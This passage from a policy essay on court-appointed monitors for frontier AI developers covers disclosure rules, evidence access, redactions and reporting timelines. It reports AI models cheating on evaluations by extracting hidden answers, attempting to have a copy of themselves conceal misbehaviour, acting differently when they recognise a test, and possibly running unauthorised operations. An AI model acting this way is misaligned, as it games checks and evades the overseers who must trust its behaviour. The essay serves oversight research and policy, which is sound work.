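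In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. In his example, an evaluator receives a lucrative job offer from the company being assessed during the assessment. He also argues that the standard is too lenient about family and friends, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

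A decree could close most of these gaps by requiring each team member to disclose recent work, shareholdings, close personal ties and any approach about a job, and to update the disclosure within a few days of a change. The monitoring organisation would disclose its major donors' stakes in AI companies. The judge could then remove someone from part of the work without losing the whole team.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend waiting periods before a developer's employee can become its auditor and before an auditor can join the developer. OpenAI's November programme includes "cool off periods" too. For a monitor, the decree could bar the developer from hiring, paying or giving equity to anyone on the team until a year after that person's last work on the case. This ban should bind the developer directly, because the judge can hold the developer in contempt and California law voids most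 contracts that restrict where a person may work.

The length of these periods is hard to choose. A year's wait might cost a researcher several hundred thousand dollars in lost pay, so the fund might have to compensate people for waiting. A two-year ban on former employees of any frontier developer would exclude many of the people who understand training best. A ban covering only the developer under the decree would leave its rivals' former employees eligible, but the developer would have good reason to worry about showing them its unreleased models.

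## What the monitor would need to see

Even an independent, expert monitor can judge only the evidence the decree makes available. In the Friday case, the monitor noticed the problem because they could see which version staff had tested and which the developer was about to release. If the developer had provided only a summary of its test scores, the release would have looked fine.

Each decision leaves its own kind of evidence, and a developer could make a false claim about safety that only one kind would expose.

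| Evidence | Decision it mainly informs | False claim that only this evidence would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the finished model | Whether to release it | That the safeguards hold, when an attack the developer never tried gets past them |
| Reasoning text and internal activity | Whether to trust a test result | That the model behaved well by habit, when it had recognised the test |
| Training records and earlier versions | Whether to continue training | That staff removed the cause of a model's deception, when they had only trained it out of sight |
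| Internal deployment logs | Whether staff may use the model | That the model never tried to get around a restriction at work, when it did |
| Staff interviews and board papers | Whether to accept a known risk | That the company's experts agreed to go ahead, when several had objected |

### Testing only the finished model

Outsiders have usually tested frontier models by giving them tasks and examining the answers. A monitor would need to do the same for some duties, because its team might find attacks that the developer's staff never thought of and so never recorded.

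A test score can still depend heavily on how the tester counts cheating. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

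If a decree had required extra safeguards above 100 hours, the developer and the plaintiff could each have picked the counting method that suited them. The decree would have needed to specify a counting rule, and the monitor would have needed a transcript of every attempt, because the scores alone would not have revealed the cheating. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of the state of the art, but it relied partly on other scores that OpenAI gave it.

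In September 2026, Apollo Research gave three reasons why testing the final version of a model shortly before release is not enough. First, some of the most severe risks may arise during internal deployment, when a model might start running without permission inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to a warning. Third, models can recognise tests and behave differently during them.

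Apollo hopes to do the deeper work it recommends, so it has a stake in this conclusion. But the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved experimental models, supports the conclusion. METR, which does similar work, found the same limit in its own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR wrote that a traditional evaluation before release could not establish whether further training was stopping such behaviour or teaching models to hide it better.

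### Whether the model recognised the test

Frontier models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes a suspicion that the task is a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model. Removing passages about being in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. A monitor who saw only the answers from the unedited runs would have recorded little more than half the misbehaviour that appeared when the passages were removed.

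The reasoning text is also incomplete. Anthropic looked for unspoken suspicion of being tested in its Mythos Preview model by analysing activations, the internal values a model computes while producing an answer. It found signs of test awareness at a rate of 6.5 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for awareness the model put into words. Reading activations involves a good deal of interpretation, so a monitor should treat such a result as a reason to run more tests rather than as proof of deception.

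Apollo wants outside evaluators to have a model's raw reasoning text and activations, versions of the model with weaker safeguards, and the ability to retrain it. Some developers can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. Apollo argues that if a developer uses this technique in its own evaluations, outside evaluators should be able to use it too.

### How training shaped the model

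A developer saves many versions of a model during training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders test some of those versions, inspect the data and scoring rules used in training, and review the developer's record of what it changed and why.

An early version of a model might write in its reasoning that it should please its graders for now to protect its own goals, and a few weeks later such passages might disappear. The model may have lost this tendency or may have stopped writing about it, and the finished version could pass the same tests either way. A monitor who examined the early version would learn that the problem had existed. The monitor could then use the training data to check whether the model had behaved this way during training and been rewarded for it, which would be more worrying than a single odd test result.

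The record of changes takes less technical skill to read. When a model starts cheating during training, staff can repair the faulty scoring rule and restart from a version saved before the problem, or they can add examples of good behaviour and continue training. Either response may be sensible. But if staff add examples of innocent-looking reasoning every time they see something alarming, they may teach the model to produce innocent-looking reasoning. To find out whether this had happened, the monitor would need a dated list of what staff noticed and how they responded.

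Apollo says it is very uncertain how much easier it is to detect a scheming model (one that covertly pursues its own goals) during training than afterwards. Researchers also haven't agreed on how much of this patching is acceptable. A decree could reasonably require the developer to keep a list of its patches, but it is too early to set a legal limit on their number.

Apollo suggests that a developer could protect its secrets by sharing only the training data used between two versions that are close together. In the Friday case, those would be the version that staff tested and the one due for release three weeks later. The monitor could put the same questions to both versions and search that data for anything related to biology. The results would be a much better basis for a decision than the engineers' assurance that the difference is trivial, though they might not be ready by Friday. Apollo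 notes that evaluators could do most of this work while training continues, so it need not delay a release if they start early enough.

### Logs, staff and internal papers

Internal use can reveal problems that no one designed a test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some of its staff a model trained to work on long tasks, then paused access because the model failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI used the failures to build new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited use. A monitor who had only the original test results would have had no reason to ask for a pause.

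After an incident, the monitor would need to confirm that something went wrong and work out why. According to The Decoder, METR says an investigator needs to be able to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. METR would also find it useful to repeat training without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. That would require the developer's computing power, and a decree would have to state who pays for it.

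Internal papers matter because a public statement can be defensible and still leave out the company's doubts. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR could assess this difference because Anthropic had given it the private version.

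Raw records can also expose small mistakes. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of how people used one of its models. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions. It thought the report's evidence was too weak to support the conclusion that the risk was very low, and agreed with that conclusion only because of other evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on material from an earlier review, including a draft of an internal assessment and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

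A company can write its documents with a future reader in mind, and an engineer who thought a test was too weak may never have said so in writing. The monitor would have to talk to that engineer, which is the kind of access companies have been most reluctant to give.

### Three experiments in access

METR and several other groups tried out different forms of access in 2026. The last four rows of the table describe OpenAI's programme.

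| Arrangement | Dates and staff | What the outsiders examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | February 16 to March 16 | Whether internal AI agents could start operating without permission | An industry report that the companies could not veto, minus the details they withheld |
| METR at Anthropic | From October; six people | Risks from Anthropic's models and safety practices | Its risk assessments, after any redactions |
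| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months, announced November 16; six people | Whether models covertly undermine control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, after any redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Announced November 16 | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Its findings, after any redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Results about released models only |
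| Goodfire at OpenAI | Announced November 16 | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four competing companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which confidential details it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits, but they had no right to approve the text. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

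METR openly acknowledged its compromises. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without public notice, so outsiders would not have known if a fifth company had joined and then left. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It depended on good relationships with the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. These compromises probably helped persuade four rivals to take part, but a court could not accept them from a monitor.

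The October arrangement at Anthropic gives deeper access to one company. 春夏冬 (2026) reported for a Japanese news site, in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, that six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their findings. It can still require some redactions, as it did for METR's November assessment. EconoTimes (2026) added in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* that the company supplies their equipment and workspace. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned in the same article that access must come with expertise and repeatable tests.

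Anthropic said it went this far because it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as the company does and to publish reasoned conclusions. That is close to what a court would want from a monitor, except that Anthropic can end the arrangement.

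OpenAI divided the work among four groups. METR can choose its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for its results). METR and OpenAI intend to test OpenAI's monitoring later. Transluce can review selected tests, many transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce can also examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can't publish results about that model, but its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

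Apollo Research considered it essential to be able to explain the limits of its work publicly, and some of those limits are significant. According to a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer worried about an upcoming release would have good reason not to make contact.

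Critics compared these terms with the employee-like access that Sam Altman had promised on September 12. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of the groups could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had started the pilots voluntarily but thought they did not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce's own announcement supports the critics by describing the access as not comparable to an employee's.

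OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin cautiously, but it can't fully explain why OpenAI gave less access than Anthropic, which had no such standards either when it worked with METR a month earlier.

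### How certain the monitor could be

A monitor with more access can be more certain of its findings, and a decree shouldn't demand findings that its access terms can't support. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation.

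AAL-1 corresponded to best practice in AI at the time. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look more broadly at its risks. At AAL-4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and thought that nobody could yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

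The scale is meant for audits rather than court orders, so matching it to the duties in a decree takes some judgment. AAL-1 would be enough for most listed steps, because a monitor can compare two file fingerprints or rerun a test without knowing much about the rest of the company. It would also let the monitor check whether a score had crossed a threshold. The monitor would need AAL-2, with access to training records and earlier attempts, to find out whether the developer had kept that score low by testing badly. The monitor would also need AAL-2 to check a duty to follow a whole safety framework, since frameworks cover internal use, governance and incidents too.

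Checking a safety case would require at least AAL-2, and sometimes more. The monitor can test a developer's claim that its model can't help anyone build a weapon. But to verify that the model has never tried to escape control, the monitor has to know that nobody left an incident out of the records. Bans are hard to verify for the same reason. Fully proving that staff never ran a model without monitoring would require AAL-3 or AAL-4, so for now a monitor could report only that it had found no violation.

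Careful drafting can reduce this problem. The decree could require the developer to produce a monitoring log for every internal session, rather than only banning unmonitored use. The monitor could then compare those logs with the separate records of when the developer's computers ran the model. A session without a log would be a breach, even if nothing bad happened during it. A company could still evade this check by falsifying both sets of records, but that would take more people and carry greater legal risk than leaving something out of a report.

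In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doubts that there is much to audit yet, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra argues that outsiders more urgently need to produce new evidence by forming and testing their own hypotheses. A precise decree would partly answer that objection by giving the monitor specific statements to check. But a developer could keep every promise in the decree and still be running a serious risk, so the monitor should also be able to run experiments that the decree does not list. The decree would have to authorise this expressly, since the appeals court in Apple's case read the monitor's task so narrowly.

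### What a court order adds to voluntary access

Under a decree, a developer would have to keep providing what the order required until it persuaded the judge to change the order. It could not quietly leave halfway through an assessment, and it would not have the final say over requests for more access, the way OpenAI does with Transluce.

The decree needs to define the monitor's right of access as precisely as the developer's other duties. Google's committee got documents fastest when it knew exactly what to ask for, so a decree could list each kind of evidence and set a deadline for providing it. The deadline might be one business day for the fingerprint of a tested file and ten for a set of training data. The decree could also name the systems that the monitor may search without asking.

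Any such list will become outdated as researchers develop new ways to examine models. Apollo's proposed "access parity" rule could help. If a developer's own evaluators relied on a certain kind of access, outside evaluators would get equivalent access unless the developer could show that it was unnecessary or that an alternative worked as well. A judge could apply that rule to tools developed after the decree. The decree would still need the list, though, because under the parity rule alone, a developer that had never examined its model's activations would not have to give the monitor access to them.

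A court order could also require the developer to preserve evidence. Companies already have to keep relevant records when they expect a lawsuit, but that duty may end when the dispute is settled. Keeping everything would be unrealistic because a large training run produces so many transcripts and saved model versions. A reasonable minimum would be every version that the developer tests or lets staff use, the transcripts of all required tests, the list of changes made during training, and a random sample of the rest. The order should make losing a required record a breach in itself. Otherwise, the plaintiff would have to prove what the missing record contained.

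Employees would also have stronger protection. California's SB 53 already protects staff who report serious dangers, but only if their job involves managing the risk of critical incidents and they report to public authorities or certain people inside the company. A private monitor would probably not qualify as either. A decree could let any employee speak to the monitor alone, without telling a manager and regardless of any confidentiality agreement. If the company punished someone for doing so, the judge could hold it in contempt.

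Some staff would still keep quiet, especially on a small team where a manager could guess who had talked. A private conversation is also weak evidence in court if the employee won't testify. The monitor could often solve both problems by using the conversation only to find the right document. If an engineer mentioned that the biology tests were three weeks old, the monitor could request the two file fingerprints without identifying the engineer.

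Even with a court order, the monitor normally couldn't see privileged legal advice, which the Meta settlement also excludes. This could become a serious gap if a developer asked its lawyers to commission the risk reviews that executives read before a release. The decree should require the developer to hand over test results, incident records and safety reviews, whoever commissioned them, and let it withhold only the legal advice itself.

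## Confidentiality and public reporting

The public shouldn't read everything that a monitor with that much access would collect. Some of it would help an attacker or a competitor, and some would only embarrass the developer. If the decree treats all of it as "confidential information", the developer can hide the embarrassing parts along with the dangerous ones.

### Six kinds of secret

| Secret | Who disclosure could harm | Who could misuse the claim of secrecy | A workable rule |
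|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone, if thieves run the model without safeguards | The developer, to refuse tests | The monitor tests the model on the developer's systems and takes no copy |
| Training methods | The developer, and the public if rivals speed up | The developer, to hide weak safety work | The monitor, the judge and the plaintiff's experts may read them |
| Dangerous findings | The victims of an attack | The developer or the monitor, to avoid defending a result | Details go only to people who must fix the problem or rule on it |
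| User data | The users | The developer, to withhold records of a model misbehaving | The developer removes names, and the monitor spot-checks the originals |
| Privileged legal advice | The developer, which needs frank advice | The developer, by running safety reviews through its lawyers | The developer lists what it withholds, and a judge can check the list |
| National security matters | The country | Officials, to bury a failure, or the developer, by borrowing the label | Only the government can make the claim, in writing |

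Model weights are the easiest secret to handle, because no report needs to include them. The other secrets have to be written down somewhere, and a small mistake can then put them at risk. In one of the attacks METR (2026) reported, the attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of METR's systems that it had accidentally exposed.

National security classification raises a problem that a decree can't solve. The federal government, unlike a developer, can classify information, and a state attorney general's lawyers may lack the clearance to read it. The state could then be unable to read part of the evidence in its own case.

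Training methods will probably cause the most arguments, since the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about safety. In the Friday case, the developer might say that disclosing the length of the last round of training would reveal its methods to rivals. The monitor would need that fact to explain why the old test results may no longer hold.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

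Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment of November 5, 2026, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them.

METR used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the items METR saw but could not describe include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much the company's methods have improved), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe clearly without revealing what was redacted.

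From a table of redactions, readers can see where material was removed from the argument and roughly what it covered. They know, for instance, that METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, which bear closely on the question. But they can't tell how strongly those estimates supported the conclusion, or whether Anthropic needed to hide them.

An outside reader can still check some of the reasoning. METR's published analysis of benchmark scores estimates that Anthropic's results on a combined index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A reader can see from these figures alone that the benchmark evidence points to an acceleration but leaves its size uncertain.

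METR's overall judgment that progress had roughly doubled also drew on evidence that readers can't see, and Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous. Readers also can't check METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws from the assessment, as one of its main conclusions, that no observed bottleneck would stop progress from accelerating further. That conclusion is alarming, and it concerns a subject on which Anthropic had redacted the details.

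A list of redactions can also miss evidence that was never in the report. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed this, but the dropped check produced no finding to redact. In its earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had no specific redactions to comment on. The risk report nevertheless relied heavily on internal tests and surveys that it only summarised, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence.

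### Secrecy from the public and secrecy from overseers

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other AI developers. This concern is serious even apart from the company's profits. If Anthropic has found ways to improve its models much faster, publishing them could help less careful companies do the same. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping its methods secret, so it is a poor choice to make the final decision about what to redact. Cotra objects more broadly that nobody can develop safety standards while everyone depends on opaque judgments.

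*UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on November 27 Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full document or an explanation of each redaction. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4. In her letter, White (2026) gave one general reason for all the redactions, accepted that they make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

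Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but wrote that this did not rule out showing it to his committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

Byrne's distinction is sound. A parliamentary committee doesn't train AI models, so the worry about helping competitors applies to it only if someone leaks the report. Every extra reader makes a leak more likely, which is a reason to control how people read the report rather than to refuse them access. Under a decree, the judge could order the developer to show the evidence to particular people, and would not have to negotiate by letter.

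### When a monitor's report becomes a court record

American courts presume that the public may read the documents a judge uses to decide a case. This presumption comes from both the common law and the First Amendment, which gives the stronger right. A judge can seal a document (close it to the public) if some other interest outweighs access. California's state courts have their own rule, which requires an overriding interest and allows no more sealing than necessary.

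Much of what a company gives its opponents in a lawsuit never becomes a court record. The lawyers exchange it under a protective order, which limits who may read it and how they may use it. Federal judges can issue these orders for "good cause", a lower standard than they apply to sealing a document they have relied on.

A monitor's report can become public or stay private. In *United States v. HSBC Bank* (2017), it stayed private. HSBC had entered a five-year deferred prosecution agreement in 2012 over alleged money-laundering and sanctions violations. The agreement called for confidential reports by a monitor. Prosecutors had asked the judge only not to count those five years toward the speedy-trial deadline. According to Midpage's summary of the case, the judge instead "approved" the agreement on condition that he keep supervising it, and ordered the government to file the monitor's report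 with him.

A member of the public then asked to read the report, and the judge ordered the release of a version of it. The Second Circuit reversed his order because the report was not a judicial document, as it had no bearing on anything he had to decide. As Junck, Maalouf and Krakaur (2017) explain in *Second Circuit Upholds Prosecutorial Discretion in Deferred Prosecution Agreements*, he could have supervised the agreement only if someone had shown impropriety, and ordering the government to file the report did not change that.

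Under a consent decree, by contrast, the judge has signed the decree, keeps jurisdiction over it and may have to decide whether the company is in contempt, so a report on compliance can easily bear on a judicial decision. The Second Circuit considered this situation in *United States v. Erie County* (2014), three years before it decided the HSBC case. A county in New York had settled a federal lawsuit over conditions in two of its jails, and consultants filed progress reports with the court. The New York Civil Liberties Union asked to see them, the trial judge refused, and the Second Circuit held that the First Amendment required their release.

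Yet a decree doesn't make every report under it public. In 2004 the insurer AIG settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and agreed in a consent decree to hire an independent consultant. A reporter, Sue Reisinger, later asked for the consultant's reports. In *SEC v. American International Group* (2013), the federal appeals court in Washington held that she had no right to them, because the consultant had not filed them with the court and the judge had not relied on them. The decree did not address disclosure, but the court supervising it had granted access to the reports once to a banking regulator and once to the House of Representatives, according to the law firm Orrick's *Consenting Adults*. The House got roughly the kind of access that Byrne wants.

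The presumption of public access may be weak even for a filed report. In *United States v. Amodeo* (1995), a court officer appointed under a consent decree to investigate corruption in a union filed most of her reports openly but gave some confidential ones directly to the judge. A newspaper sought one of these, and the Second Circuit ruled that it was presumptively public but that the judge could redact it. On a second appeal, the court found that the presumption was weak because the report had played little part in the judge's decisions, and that the judge should not have released one portion of it.

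Lawyers drafting the decree therefore have considerable influence over what the public will see. If the decree requires the monitor to file a report with the judge for use in deciding whether the developer has complied, the public has a strong claim to see it. If the monitor sends the report only to the parties, a journalist seeking access will probably lose. If the plaintiff asks the court to hold the developer in contempt, the evidence becomes harder to keep secret, because the Second Circuit has held that the First Amendment presumption of public access also applies to civil contempt proceedings.

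The plaintiff might not argue for openness. In both the HSBC and AIG cases, the government and the company opposed release. An attorney general who has announced a historic settlement has little wish to publish evidence that it isn't working. So the decree should let journalists and other outsiders ask the judge to unseal a document, and the public docket should list every sealed filing so they know what to ask for.

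Families suing over a death might also want the monitor's findings as evidence. An agreement between the developer and the state to keep a report confidential doesn't by itself stop another court from ordering the developer to hand it over. A protective order could let the families' lawyers use the relevant pages without publishing them. Developers will dislike this disclosure, and it may make some of their staff speak less freely to the monitor. The decree could reduce that risk by keeping employees' names out of the reports, but it shouldn't promise the developer that people harmed by its models will never see the reports.

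### A report in layers

A workable arrangement would start with one full report, containing all the evidence, kept in a secure room. Only the monitor's team, the judge, and a few named lawyers and experts for the plaintiff could read it there, on a computer without an internet connection. The lawyers and experts would first have to pass a conflict check and sign a confidentiality undertaking. Lawyers in software cases already inspect source code in much the same way. The court should approve the room and keep the list of visitors, since a developer that ran the room could see what the plaintiff's experts spent their time reading.

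The monitor would then write a sealed report for the judge and the government, with the findings and enough evidence to support a ruling. It would leave out instructions that would help an attacker and any detail about training that the ruling didn't require. Hackers have broken into the federal courts' electronic filing system, and courts responded by accepting their most sensitive documents only on paper or on a secure device. The monitor should file the sealed report the same way. The monitor should send it to the judge immediately, without waiting for the developer to propose redactions, because an argument over wording could use up the two days that matter in the Friday case.

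A public summary would follow within a couple of weeks. It should list every duty in the decree, along with whether the developer had met it, how confident the monitor was and why. Using the same list each time would make it hard to leave out an awkward duty without anyone noticing. Many breaches could appear there in full, because they involve no secret at all. An entry for the Friday case might read:

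> The developer was required to test the exact file planned for release but did not. It tested an earlier file, and the two files have different digital fingerprints. No evidence was withheld.

Alongside the summary, the monitor would publish a statement of what it had withheld. METR's table is a good model, as is its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which described the redactions in the public version of a report METR had read in full. For each item, the statement would give the kind of secret, the finding it affected, who had asked to withhold it, and whether the finding would stand without it. The statement should also cover requests the developer refused and checks the monitor had to abandon, so that an episode like Anthropic's dropped computing check would appear there too.

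The last part is a quick way to settle disputes over redactions. Anthropic could decide for itself what METR had to remove, whereas a developer under a decree would have to justify each deletion to someone else. A special master with a technical adviser could rule on these disputes faster than a busy judge. For example, the developer might have three business days to mark passages in the draft summary, naming the kind of secret and the harm it expected. The monitor would respond the next business day, and the special master would rule within three more. If either side appealed to the judge, the passage would stay redacted for a few more days, because publication cannot be undone.

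If the developer misses its filing deadline, its trade secret claims should lapse, but the special master should still check any passages that may need redacting to protect other people, such as users or the possible victims of an attack. Redactions about training methods should expire after perhaps a year unless the developer justifies them again, since methods that are valuable today may soon be common knowledge.

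A developer could still mark half of every draft as confidential and accept losing most of the disputes. To discourage this, the summary could report how many of the developer's confidentiality claims the special master had rejected, and the decree could make the developer pay for the time spent reviewing them.

### A finding too dangerous to describe

Suppose the monitor's biologists discover that an unreleased model can guide a novice past a difficult step in making a known pathogen, a capability the developer's own tests had missed. Describing the step would help even an attacker without access to the model.

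The monitor would record the details only in the full report and share them with the few people at the developer who have to fix the problem and with the federal officials responsible for biological threats. The judge and the plaintiff's lawyers would receive a sealed notice that the model had crossed the decree's limit for biology and that the developer could not release it without the required safeguards. They wouldn't need the details to enforce that requirement. If the developer disputed the finding, the judge would need more detail, and could hear the biologists in a closed session while leaving the rest of the hearing open.

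The public could not check such a finding for themselves, and the monitor might simply be wrong. Secrecy would then protect the monitor from criticism as well as protecting the public from an attack. The judge could reduce this risk by asking two outside biologists, with no connection to the monitor or the developer, to read the evidence in the secure room. The summary would report whether they agreed:

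> The model exceeded the limit in one biology test, and the developer may not release it without further safeguards. Two outside reviewers read the evidence and agree. The monitor has withheld the details because they could help an attacker.

Publishing even that much could be unsafe if the model were already available, since it would tell attackers that there was something to look for. In that case, the monitor should delay the notice while the developer repairs the safeguards. The delay would need an end date that only the judge could extend, because otherwise a developer could postpone the notice by repairing the safeguards slowly. If people had already downloaded the weights and no repair was possible, the judge would have to weigh the public's interest in a warning against the help it would give attackers, and might reasonably keep the notice sealed for much longer.

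The developer might also try to claim the same protection for other failures. The special master could ask whether a particular sentence would let an attacker do something they couldn't do before. A description of the difficult step plainly would. But reporting that staff skipped a required test on an unreleased model would not give an attacker any new ability, so it should appear in the summary even if it makes the developer look bad.

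## Whether the monitor could keep up with model releases

Even an unredacted report can arrive after the developer has replaced the model it describes. The 2026 Meta settlement can be used to measure this problem because it sets deadlines, in days, for an outside auditor's report and for the repairs that follow.

### One finding under Meta's timetable

Suppose one of the auditor's reports covers four quarters. After that period ends, the final version is due within 90 days, and Meta has to start fixing any failing within 180 days. If Meta broke a promise on the first day of the period, the states could wait about 455 days for the finding (365 + 90), compared with at most 90 days if Meta broke it on the last day. They could wait about 545 days after a first-day breach for Meta to start fixing it (365 + 180).

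Those are the longest waits the deadlines allow. The auditor can draft a report earlier and speak to the states at any time, so the states might learn of a serious failing within a week if the auditor notices it early.

A 455-day wait is bad for a social network but may be tolerable. If Instagram wrongly shows teenagers like counts, it will probably still be showing them 455 days later, and the repair will still help. A frontier developer may have replaced the model several times by then.

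When OpenAI releases a major model, it publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists the system cards for models that Apollo tested:

| OpenAI model | Date of system card | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 28 |
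| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | 77 |

The list stops in July and leaves out any model that Apollo didn't test, so it gives a minimum for the year.

If OpenAI had been under a decree with Meta's deadlines and had skipped a required test of GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, the last day of a reporting period, the final report would have been due by May 6. By then, OpenAI had released two newer models. The repair could have started as late as August 4, after OpenAI had released a third.

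If February 5 was instead the first day of the period, the report would be due around May 6, 2027, and the repair would have to start by early August 2027. The four models from February to July came out 51 days apart on average. At that rate, OpenAI would release eight more models before the report was due and ten before the repair had to start. Some might differ little from their predecessors. A finding about an old model can still expose a bad practice that affects the new ones, but it would come too late to add safeguards to the model that needed them.

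Outside reviewers who work by agreement have been quicker. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February 11 report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 on March 12, 29 days later. Its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not appear until May 8. The updated version of that review covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but not the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

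METR's deeper access later in the year didn't remove the delay. When METR disagreed with Anthropic in November about the early warning threshold, it was judging the models that the company had on July 15. The public learned of the disagreement 113 days after that date, and by then an early warning has lost much of its value.

### How fast the models are improving

The number of releases doesn't measure how much the models change between them. The best evidence on that is METR's November finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny says METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

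METR's benchmark figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the earlier period. Mowshowitz points out that a previous Anthropic system card put the figure at about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. A monitor who saw only released models might therefore underestimate the pace.

METR's overall estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how well it applies to broader abilities. The models already get nearly everything right on many of the tests.

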